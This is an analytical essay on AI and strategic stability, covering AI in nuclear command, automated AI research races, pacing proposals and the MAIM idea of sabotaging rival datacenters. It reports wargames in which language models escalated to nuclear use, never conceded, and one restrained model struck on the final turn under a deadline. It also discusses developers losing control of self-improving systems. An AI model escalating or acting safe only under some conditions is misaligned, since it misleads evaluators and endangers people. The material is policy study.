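Kimball also worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's conclusion over one's own judgment. A commander under pressure might choose from an algorithm's list of options and never think of one it left out, such as a private message to the other side. AI systems can sound confident when they are wrong, which makes the bias worse. Autonomous weapons might also hit nuclear facilities during a conventional war and provoke nuclear retaliation. Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure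 connected with nuclear weapons in its 2025 war with Pakistan.

A state that fears an attack on its leaders might go beyond using AI for advice and let a machine order retaliation if they were dead or out of contact. This could strengthen deterrence, because killing the leaders would no longer prevent a response. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that people may find nuclear threats more credible when they are backed by automated systems, because humans have less control. But if nobody can stop the machine, it could also retaliate after a false alarm.

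Whether AI in nuclear command is stabilizing depends on the job it does and on what governments do with the time it saves. AI that checks alarms or keeps communications working will usually make it easier for leaders to wait before deciding to launch, while AI that shortens the time from alarm to launch will usually make it harder, even if the software is the same.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

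Little evidence exists on how current AI models would behave if they helped decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

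On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it actually did. The two models moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one, and only the model whose choice had been replaced was told. Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline.

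At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the rival's homeland. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated a lesser nuclear action. Opponents reduced their own level of force after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

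Deadlines changed the models' behavior a great deal. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of those it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it won 75 percent and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. In one game it held back for 18 turns, and its opponent predicted that it would continue to do so, but it launched a large nuclear campaign on the last turn. Claude won every open-ended game against the other models but only a third of those with deadlines.

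The rules explain part of this, because the side that had escalated more gained territory after each turn, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. A model playing to win therefore had a reason to escalate that a real leader, who has to live in the country afterwards, wouldn't have. The instructions also pushed the models toward particular choices. One leader had a reputation for unpredictability and a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Payne reports that in all the games about a rising power, the models argued for acting before the balance of power shifted, but that isn't surprising when the scenario had suggested it.

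Payne points out that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. No humans played the same game, so his results don't show that the models were more aggressive than people would have been, though he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

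The experiment shows that a model can look safe under one set of conditions and act very differently under another, though it can't be used to estimate how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear use. A government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have judged it too cautious. That caution disappeared under time pressure, which nuclear crises tend to involve, so a test of an AI adviser has to include time pressure.

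### Promises of human control

Nobody in this debate proposes letting a language model launch missiles, and governments have agreed on that point most easily. On 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers the final decision but leaves each country free to use AI for warning, analysis and the preparation of options, where most of the dangers Kimball describes arise. France and Britain have a broader policy that also promises human involvement in the actions critical to informing such a decision.

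The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025) went further than the American and Chinese statement by demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. The Assembly warned that AI could distort decisions, shorten the time for them and produce false outputs, any of which might lead to accidental or unauthorized nuclear use. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how humans would stay in control.

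In the committee vote that November, 115 countries voted for the resolution, 8 voted against and 44 abstained, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, reports that every nuclear weapons state opposed the final resolution or abstained, including the four whose promises of human control the Assembly had cited. In December 2026, 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons repeated the call for human control at a conference that the nuclear powers didn't attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

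A promise of human control is also hard to check, because an outsider can't see whether the officer who approves a launch has thought about it or simply accepted a recommendation. Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient, since governments haven't agreed on definitions or a means of enforcement. He suggests technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading toward nuclear escalation. He also wants nuclear powers to give up plans for prompt retaliation. That would make an error by an AI warning system less dangerous, because leaders would no longer have to decide before they knew whether an attack was real.

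## Automated AI research and the fear of a rival's sudden lead

A state that automates AI research might move ahead in cyber operations, weapons design and the economy at the same time, because its AI would build better AI. This could threaten a rival more broadly than AI that finds submarines, which threatens weapons the rival already has. Some writers on strategy therefore treat automated AI research as the most destabilizing AI capability, although it isn't a weapon.

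### How a lead can grow or shrink

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already delegates a growing share of its AI development to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that, with enough compute, this could lead to an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The company writes that it has not reached that point and doesn't consider it inevitable.

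Automated AI research can form a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, and the research produces better AI. The loop slows down because discoveries become harder once researchers have made the easy ones, and because testing new ideas takes compute, which AI can't create quickly.

An example shows how much depends on limited compute and on whether improvements get harder. Two developers have to make the same series of improvements, and the leader starts six months before its rival. The first improvement takes six months. Each improvement lets AI do four times as much research work, while the compute for experiments stays the same. If labor and compute matter equally, research speed grows with the square root of labor, so each improvement doubles it. The time the next improvement takes then depends on how much more work it needs than the last.

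| Work needed for each improvement, compared with the last | Months the leader spends on successive improvements | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | By month 11.25 the leader has made four improvements and the rival none |
| Twice as much | 6, 6, 6, 6 | The leader stays one improvement ahead |
| Three times as much | 6, 9, 13.5, 20.25 | By month 28.5 the lead has shrunk to less than half an improvement |

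The rival is always six months behind, but the amount of progress made in six months changes. The pattern in the top row can't continue for long, because it would require the leader to make infinitely many improvements within a year. Real developers would run short of chips, electricity or ideas first.

More compute can help the rival. If it has four times as much for experiments, its research goes twice as fast. The rival then draws level after a year if each improvement takes twice as much work as the last, but only keeps the gap at one improvement if the work stays the same.

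The rival can also steal the leader's technology. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that the leading AI companies are far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from doing so. Since a thief would still need compute, a lead in research alone may end much sooner than a lead in chips.

### The argument in five premises

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys what experts expect from advanced AI and calls one set of views the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect that once AI does most AI research, any gap between the leader and the others can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. If chips or energy run short, they think AI may help to produce more. They expect the leader to then use its AI to develop weapons that could disarm everyone else at little cost. The paper quotes Leopold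 Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which suggests that a lead of mere months could be decisive.

For this to make a rival attack, five things have to be true:

1. The feedback loop can be fast.
2. The leader can turn better AI into military power.
3. The rival sees this coming.
4. The rival can still stop it.
5. Attacking looks better to the rival than waiting.

These premises correspond to the terms of the inequality for preventive attack, r · q · L > K. Here r is the rival's chance of stopping the program by attacking, q is its estimate of the chance that the program leads to a decisive advantage, L is the harm it expects to follow, and K is what it would lose by attacking. If the rival foresees a fast loop and usable military power, its estimates of q and L rise. If all five premises hold, the rival has a reason to attack even in peacetime.

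### Evidence on the speed of the loop

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

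The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence the team found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up.

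Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for accelerated AI research at twice the best sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this, but relying on expectations makes the announcement partly a forecast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

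Cotra also calculates how much faster researchers must work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute, so for software alone to double the pace, it must improve two to three times as fast as before. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor must grow by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Sustaining the faster pace takes still more labor because the easy discoveries run out sooner, so Cotra estimates roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

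Kwa (2026), also at METR, started instead from the fact that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code was of similar quality, all of Kwa's models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

If ten times the labor only doubles the pace, limited compute and harder problems are greatly slowing the loop, and a rival with large datacenters has time to respond. But AI's contribution is still growing, and Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

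A doubled pace doesn't prove that the acceleration is compounding. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page on the forum LessWrong, a pseudonymous writer responded to METR's report by noting that progress in OpenAI's models had sped up by about the same factor in 2024. Nobody attributed that speed-up to AI assistance, because coding agents weren't good enough yet. The usual explanation was reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 may be the same effect a year later. If so, its pace would stay at the new level, as OpenAI's did.

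Reinforcement learning can produce large gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning.

That measure has also changed abruptly. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast.

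AI-driven research is one possible cause of a sudden advance. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes a more ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of human research at once, using compute it hadn't been able to exploit. gw doesn't insist on this explanation but thinks others should be measured against it.

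The evidence is fairly strong that both companies have sped up, but weaker that each speed-up leads to further ones, and much of the evidence on that second point is secret. A cautious government couldn't rule out a lead that suddenly widens, though it couldn't point to one that already has.

### Turning better AI into military power

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr doubts that any single advance would bring a decisive advantage. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive in some fields long before others. He considers biology and strategic decisions too complex and unpredictable for intelligence alone to master. Even where AI helps, people have to validate discoveries and factories have to make the products, which can take years. On this view, a rival would never face a single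 moment when the leader became unbeatable.

Small steps can still come quickly. In the top row of the table, the leader makes three more improvements in just over five months, and none of them has to look like a threshold. Mazarr's point about production is stronger, because a faster AI researcher doesn't make a shipyard or a missile test range work proportionately faster. James Fearon has argued that even very advanced AI would be unlikely to defeat a well-protected nuclear force, which limits what a leader could do with its lead.

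Software doesn't have to be manufactured the way weapons hardware does. The capabilities that Amadori and colleagues list include cyberattacks that might disable a rival's ability to retaliate. If automated research produced a sudden military advantage, it would probably appear first in such attacks, and much later in anything that required thousands of new interceptors or drones.

### Whether a rival would notice

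People with access to the companies have had trouble measuring how much AI accelerates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

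The results also surprised specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once and its pace otherwise stayed the same. Data on the unreleased models weakens that argument, but a foreign government would have to steal or infer that data.

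A rival has no reason to attack over progress it hasn't noticed, but if it knows it is missing information, it may imagine a breakthrough that hasn't happened. Sarah Kreps would shorten the period of uncertainty with a faster, more visible race. Brundage, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers that speed the danger.

Kreps compares the present with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union, unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions, went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She assumes enough openness for governments and competing companies to follow one another's benchmark results and the scale of their training. She concedes that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that opens up may lose ground to one that doesn't. She proposes small steps that others can check, such as tracking compute and energy use.

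Brundage gives evidence that competition already leads companies to cut corners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Companies had once held some models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a model. He accepts that better safety processes explain part of the change.

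The two also expected different timelines. Kreps put full artificial general intelligence 15 to 30 years away, so in her view a fast race would spare the world decades of uncertainty. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, a faster race could shorten the ambiguous period only a little, and the time for safety work is already short.

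Events in 2026 offer Kreps limited support. OpenAI published its loss figures although they show competitors more clearly where the company stands, as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic opened its records to METR but kept the most informative evidence from the public. Progress sped up in both cases, but only some of it became visible.

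Openness may not reassure a rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that a state would be especially likely to risk war if its rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid self-improvement. Kreps's advice therefore suits a close race, in which each side sees that the other isn't about to pull away. When one side is far ahead, better information could give the weaker side a reason to act.

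### Why waiting may still look better than attacking

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, assumed rapid technical progress and developed a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive war. They considered three scenarios in which such a war might begin and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They found that an attack would more likely be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent one. Another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same conclusions.

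The inequality suggests why a state with a monopoly on the technology might be more likely to attack than a state that is behind. The monopolist can use the technology in the attack, which raises r, and perhaps to defend itself against retaliation, which lowers K. It also knows that the technology works and that a rival could build it too, so its estimate of q may be high. The state that is behind has weaker tools and has to guess whether the technology works. This reverses the usual account, in which a frightened follower attacks the leader. It also fits the dominance doctrine, since some of its supporters imagine the winner using its advantage to shut down every other AI program.

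For a state that is behind, several of the premises conflict. A fast loop increases the danger but leaves little time to respond. In the top row of the table, a government that became convinced only after the leader's second improvement, in month 9, would have a little over two months before the fourth. A slow loop leaves more time, but the lead grows less, so an attack would prevent less. The argument for attacking is strongest when progress is fast enough to be frightening but slow enough to interrupt.

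Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to expect restraint. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to eliminate the rival's program. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. Mazarr raises a related objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Mazarr argues that nobody can say at what point in another country's progress an attack should begin.

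Rendall and colleagues worry about two exceptions. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. An AI race could also help turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, though such a war would have other causes too.

A frightened government is more likely to spy, sabotage or speed up its own program than to bomb a datacenter, because a covert intrusion is far less damaging than a war between nuclear powers.

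Speeding up is the easiest of these responses, and the one in which automated research most clearly fails the arms control test. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Companies face similar pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's first filing for its stock offering, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

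China has been calmer so far. Rendall and colleagues don't think it is determined to race to superintelligence yet. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. That might change if the United States visibly pulled ahead, or if China believed a rumor that it had.

### Whether pacing would change the verdict

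In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. That November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but suggested legislation requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

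Such a wait would matter most in the dangerous case, the top row of the table. If both developers wait three months after every improvement, neither can make more than two improvements in six months, however fast their AI becomes. A six-month lead is therefore never worth more than two improvements. With a two-month wait, the limit is three. The leader stays ahead, but a rival has less reason to fear losing everything within a few weeks.

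If only the leader waits, it loses its lead. It finishes its second improvement in month 12 but can't use it for research until month 15. By then its rival has also made two improvements. Both finish a third in month 16.5, and the rival pulls ahead while the leader waits again. This explains why Anthropic, as Mowshowitz reads its filing, won't pace its development alone. The same problem limits what an American law could do for stability between states, because the law could slow the race among American companies but wouldn't bind Chinese ones.

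Developers would also need to agree on what to measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal for common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining might therefore push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Lorica notes has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, and progress would then resume with the kind of sudden jump that pacing is supposed to prevent.

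Another drawback of pacing is that a longer wait between improvements leaves more time in which sabotage could still work, so r may rise even as q falls, and a frightened rival might notice this. For pacing to work, the rival would also have to believe that the wait was real. From outside, a datacenter serving customers may look much like one running automated research, and the hardware that might someday make it possible to tell them apart isn't yet in place.

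## The ability to sabotage a rival's AI datacenters

A government that fears a rival's AI program but doesn't want a war might try to damage the datacenters where the rival trains its models. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that great powers could keep one another in check this way, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Cold War theorists usually considered it dangerous for a state to be able to disable a rival's retaliatory forces, but the paper treats the ability to disable a rival's AI program as stabilizing.

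### How MAIM is supposed to keep the peace

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics. A state that alone controlled superintelligence might develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and even undermine nuclear deterrence. Its rivals couldn't rely on its promises, and Russia, for example, wouldn't be reassured if the United States pledged peaceful use. The developer might also lose control of its system, endangering allies as well as enemies. For either reason, other states would try to disable the project before it succeeded. A government that understood this would expect a bid for dominance to fail, and so wouldn't make one.

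Hendrycks and Khoja call such sabotage preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. It is prevention by the usual definitions, because the danger is what the rival might do with its AI later rather than an imminent attack.

They think AI development is easy to disrupt. Frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most AI companies protect their information poorly, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself against these threats, but only by spending time and money it would rather put into research.

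*Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, describes a ladder of increasingly severe measures against a rival's AI development. A state would start with espionage and could then escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on AI facilities, and finally wider hostilities against non-AI targets. After each step, the developer can back down, and the attacker can see whether that measure was enough before trying a harsher one.

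Hendrycks and Khoja list several measures to keep this process under control. States would discuss which projects would provoke sabotage and how they would respond, and would open their AI work to some inspection. They would also avoid hardening their facilities so heavily that a rival saw it as a drastic escalation. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, mentions another measure in the plan, building datacenters in rural areas, where an attack would not kill civilians.

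Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the proposal mixes a prediction with a recommendation. States might sabotage one another's AI whether or not anyone thinks they should. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is then about 25 percent. These numbers are one researcher's judgments, but they show that MAIM may be unlikely even if each step in the argument is more likely than not.

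### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Mazarr objects that MAIM inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, neither superpower could gain by striking first because neither could disarm the other. Under MAIM, each power would hold back because the other could disable its program, so the threat of a first strike would become permanent policy.

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. They argue that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, and that the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons would survive and would very probably reach their targets. Nuclear weapons don't launch themselves, and both governments understand the situation. AI development has no such clear trigger, may take place in hidden or scattered facilities, and could escape the developers' control. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics shouldn't judge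 MAIM by the standards of retaliation, because a state that sabotages a project it fears doesn't first need to survive an attack or identify the attacker.

They are right about that, and MAIM has another advantage. Destroying a missile in its silo removes a threat to the attacker, but damaging a datacenter generally doesn't stop its owner from sabotaging the attacker's datacenters in return, as a defender of MAIM pointed out in a reply to Wildeford and Delaney. So neither side can protect its own program by striking first. In the preemption inequality, striking first is then about as bad as being struck first, which puts the strike threshold close to 1. This would change if the AI running in the datacenters began to plan and carry out cyberattacks, because disabling it would then disarm the rival.

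Arnold still fears a spiral in which each side might decide to attack first because it expects the other to attack once superintelligence seems near. But to protect itself this way, a state would have to hit the rival's missiles and cyber forces as well as its datacenters. That would be an ordinary war between great powers, and the usual reasons not to start one would apply.

The threat of sabotage would more likely make developers hurry. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike. A developer that expects sabotage therefore has a reason to work faster and in secret. This incentive weakens arms-race stability, even if neither side feels pressure to attack in a crisis.

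### Knowing how far a rival has got

To sabotage the right project at the right time, a government has to know what its rival is doing. Arnold argues that chips, compute and datacenters, the easiest things to count, don't show this reliably. Better algorithms and model designs may matter just as much and are far harder to see from outside. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, developed its R1 model for considerably less than American companies spent on frontier models, and senior American policymakers said its release in January 2025 surprised them. A government can also overestimate its rival. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service.

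The United States would probably also know less about China's AI development than China would know about America's. Arnold counts at least a dozen labs developing frontier models in the United States, many of them with lax security. Chinese labs release more of their models openly but are probably much harder to infiltrate. If so, American officials would have to guess more than Chinese officials and would be more likely to assume the worst.

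A spy who can report on a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too, and the rival can't tell which the spy came to do. Both governments would also have a reason to spread false information that made them look further behind than they were.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come with any race to superintelligence and that MAIM's inspections would reduce them. They add that, in most projections, getting from fully automated AI research to superintelligence takes months to years, which leaves time to act. Delaney thinks China would have both a reason and the time to act only if progress were neither very fast nor very slow.

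Poor intelligence would make any race more dangerous, but it does more harm if governments have already decided to respond to suspicion with sabotage. Inspections might not reduce the uncertainty much, since METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic varied widely even with the company's help.

### Drawing a line that both sides can recognize

MIRI argues that deterrence needs a red line, meaning an act that will trigger a response. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, the other side must be able to tell when the rival crosses it, and both sides must know where it is. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research.

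MIRI thinks this line fails all three conditions. AI takes over research gradually, so a developer can approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A model trained to write ordinary software may turn out to be good at AI research too, and developers can improve it further after training. Once a rival noticed that research was fully automated, it might have very little time left to act.

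The plan is also circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect without inspections. MIRI sees no way around this except to threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, and it expects states to resist that kind of blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise threshold for retaliation. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would be.

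In these examples, the deterred government knows that the acts are hostile. An AI company improves its research tools every week for commercial reasons, and may not realize that it is getting close to the point at which a rival would act. Vague threats would work less well against this work, unless the rival also gave warnings along the way.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose to give such warnings through sabotage, since early, mild attacks would show a developer that it was close to a line. But they also say that MAIM works even when nobody can trace the sabotage. It is hard for sabotage to be both a warning and untraceable, because a developer who mistakes an intrusion for a hardware fault receives no warning. To make the warning recognizable, an attacker has to give up some of the deniability that made the attack less risky.

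MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large datacenters. Other governments could see these more easily and would have plenty of time to respond. But such a line would stop the development of all advanced AI, including the beneficial kind. A government that enforced it would be threatening a rival's whole AI industry, which the rival would be much less likely to tolerate.

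### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Soon after the proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a developer loses its program whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers sabotage, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would apply only to the most dangerous methods, so a developer could keep its program by choosing a slower and more open path.

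That reply works if sabotage is reliable enough. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the case for racing, which they reject, as a game in which each state gets 3 if both hold back, while a state that races alone gets 4. Without sabotage, a state therefore gains by racing if its rival holds back. If a state racing alone has a chance r of losing everything to sabotage, racing is worth 4 × (1 − r). This is less than 3 when r is above 0.25, so even fairly unreliable sabotage is enough to deter racing in this game.

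The numbers in the game only rank the outcomes, so the actual gain from racing might be much greater. If a state values dominance at 100 and restraint at 40, sabotage must succeed more than 60 percent of the time before restraint becomes the better choice. MAIM's supporters believe superintelligence could bring total dominance, but a government becomes harder to deter the more it shares that belief.

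MIRI doubts that sabotage could be so reliable. Developers monitor training closely and can restore an earlier saved version of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it might have reached. In two tabletop exercises that simulated an AI race, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both programs continued at a slower pace. This result is plausible, though a few games are weak evidence. Sabotage that succeeds 30 percent of the time may be worth attempting but too weak to deter, in which case states would constantly sabotage each other without restraining their AI development.

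A delay could still matter. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States, so a six-month delay to the American program would have erased the American lead if Chinese developers kept working. But China would then be using sabotage to win the race. Delaney expects such sabotage to provoke American escalation, and thinks Washington would more readily accept a slowdown that applied to both countries.

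The threat of physical strikes raises other doubts. Mazarr repeats his argument with Rehman and Mueller that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer in effect that so many strikes would be unnecessary, because frontier development depends on a few enormous sites. The two sides are describing different goals. Interrupting one training project might require hitting a few datacenters, but crippling a whole industry would require far more strikes.

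A rival might also deter the strike. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, as Wildeford and Delaney read it, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They suspect that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Current norms also discourage a strike, since training an AI model is a normal commercial activity and firing missiles at a datacenter is not. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but it took the use of nuclear weapons and years of crises to change nuclear norms.

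Rehman and colleagues worried most about the effect on governments that took the threat seriously. They warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government would watch the other's AI program obsessively without knowing when the critical moment had come.

### What better cyber defense would do

The inequality for preventive attack, r · q · L > K, shows what protecting datacenters would and wouldn't achieve. As before, r is the chance that an attack works, q is the feared chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage, L is the loss that advantage would bring, and K is the loss from attacking. Let L be 100, and suppose that covert sabotage is unreliable but has a low K, while a missile strike is effective but has a very high K.

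| Form of attack | r | K | Worthwhile when q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.3 | 5 | 0.17 |
| Missile strike | 0.8 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Covert sabotage after the rival improves its cyber defenses | 0.04 | 5 | 1.25 (never) |
| Missile strike after the rival disperses its datacenters | 0.4 | 60 | 1.5 (never) |

At a q of 0.2, covert sabotage removes an expected loss of 6 at a cost of 5, so it is just worthwhile. A missile strike at that level of fear would not be close to worthwhile. At a q of 0.8, the missile strike removes an expected loss of 64 at a cost of 60, but sabotage is still the better choice because it removes a loss of 24 at a cost of 5.

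Suppose the rival improves only its cyber defenses. A government that puts q at 0.5 would have tried sabotage before and now doesn't attack at all, which is an improvement. A government that puts q at 0.8 loses sabotage as a less drastic option but still has a reason to use missiles. Better cyber defense therefore stops moderately frightened governments from attacking, but may lead a very frightened one to launch missiles.

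Leaving covert sabotage available only partly protects against a missile strike. In the example, covert sabotage fails 70 percent of the time, and a government that still puts q at 0.8 after failing has the same reason to launch missiles as before. However, Delaney points out that if China began with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, the two governments could use the time to negotiate before the conflict became a war.

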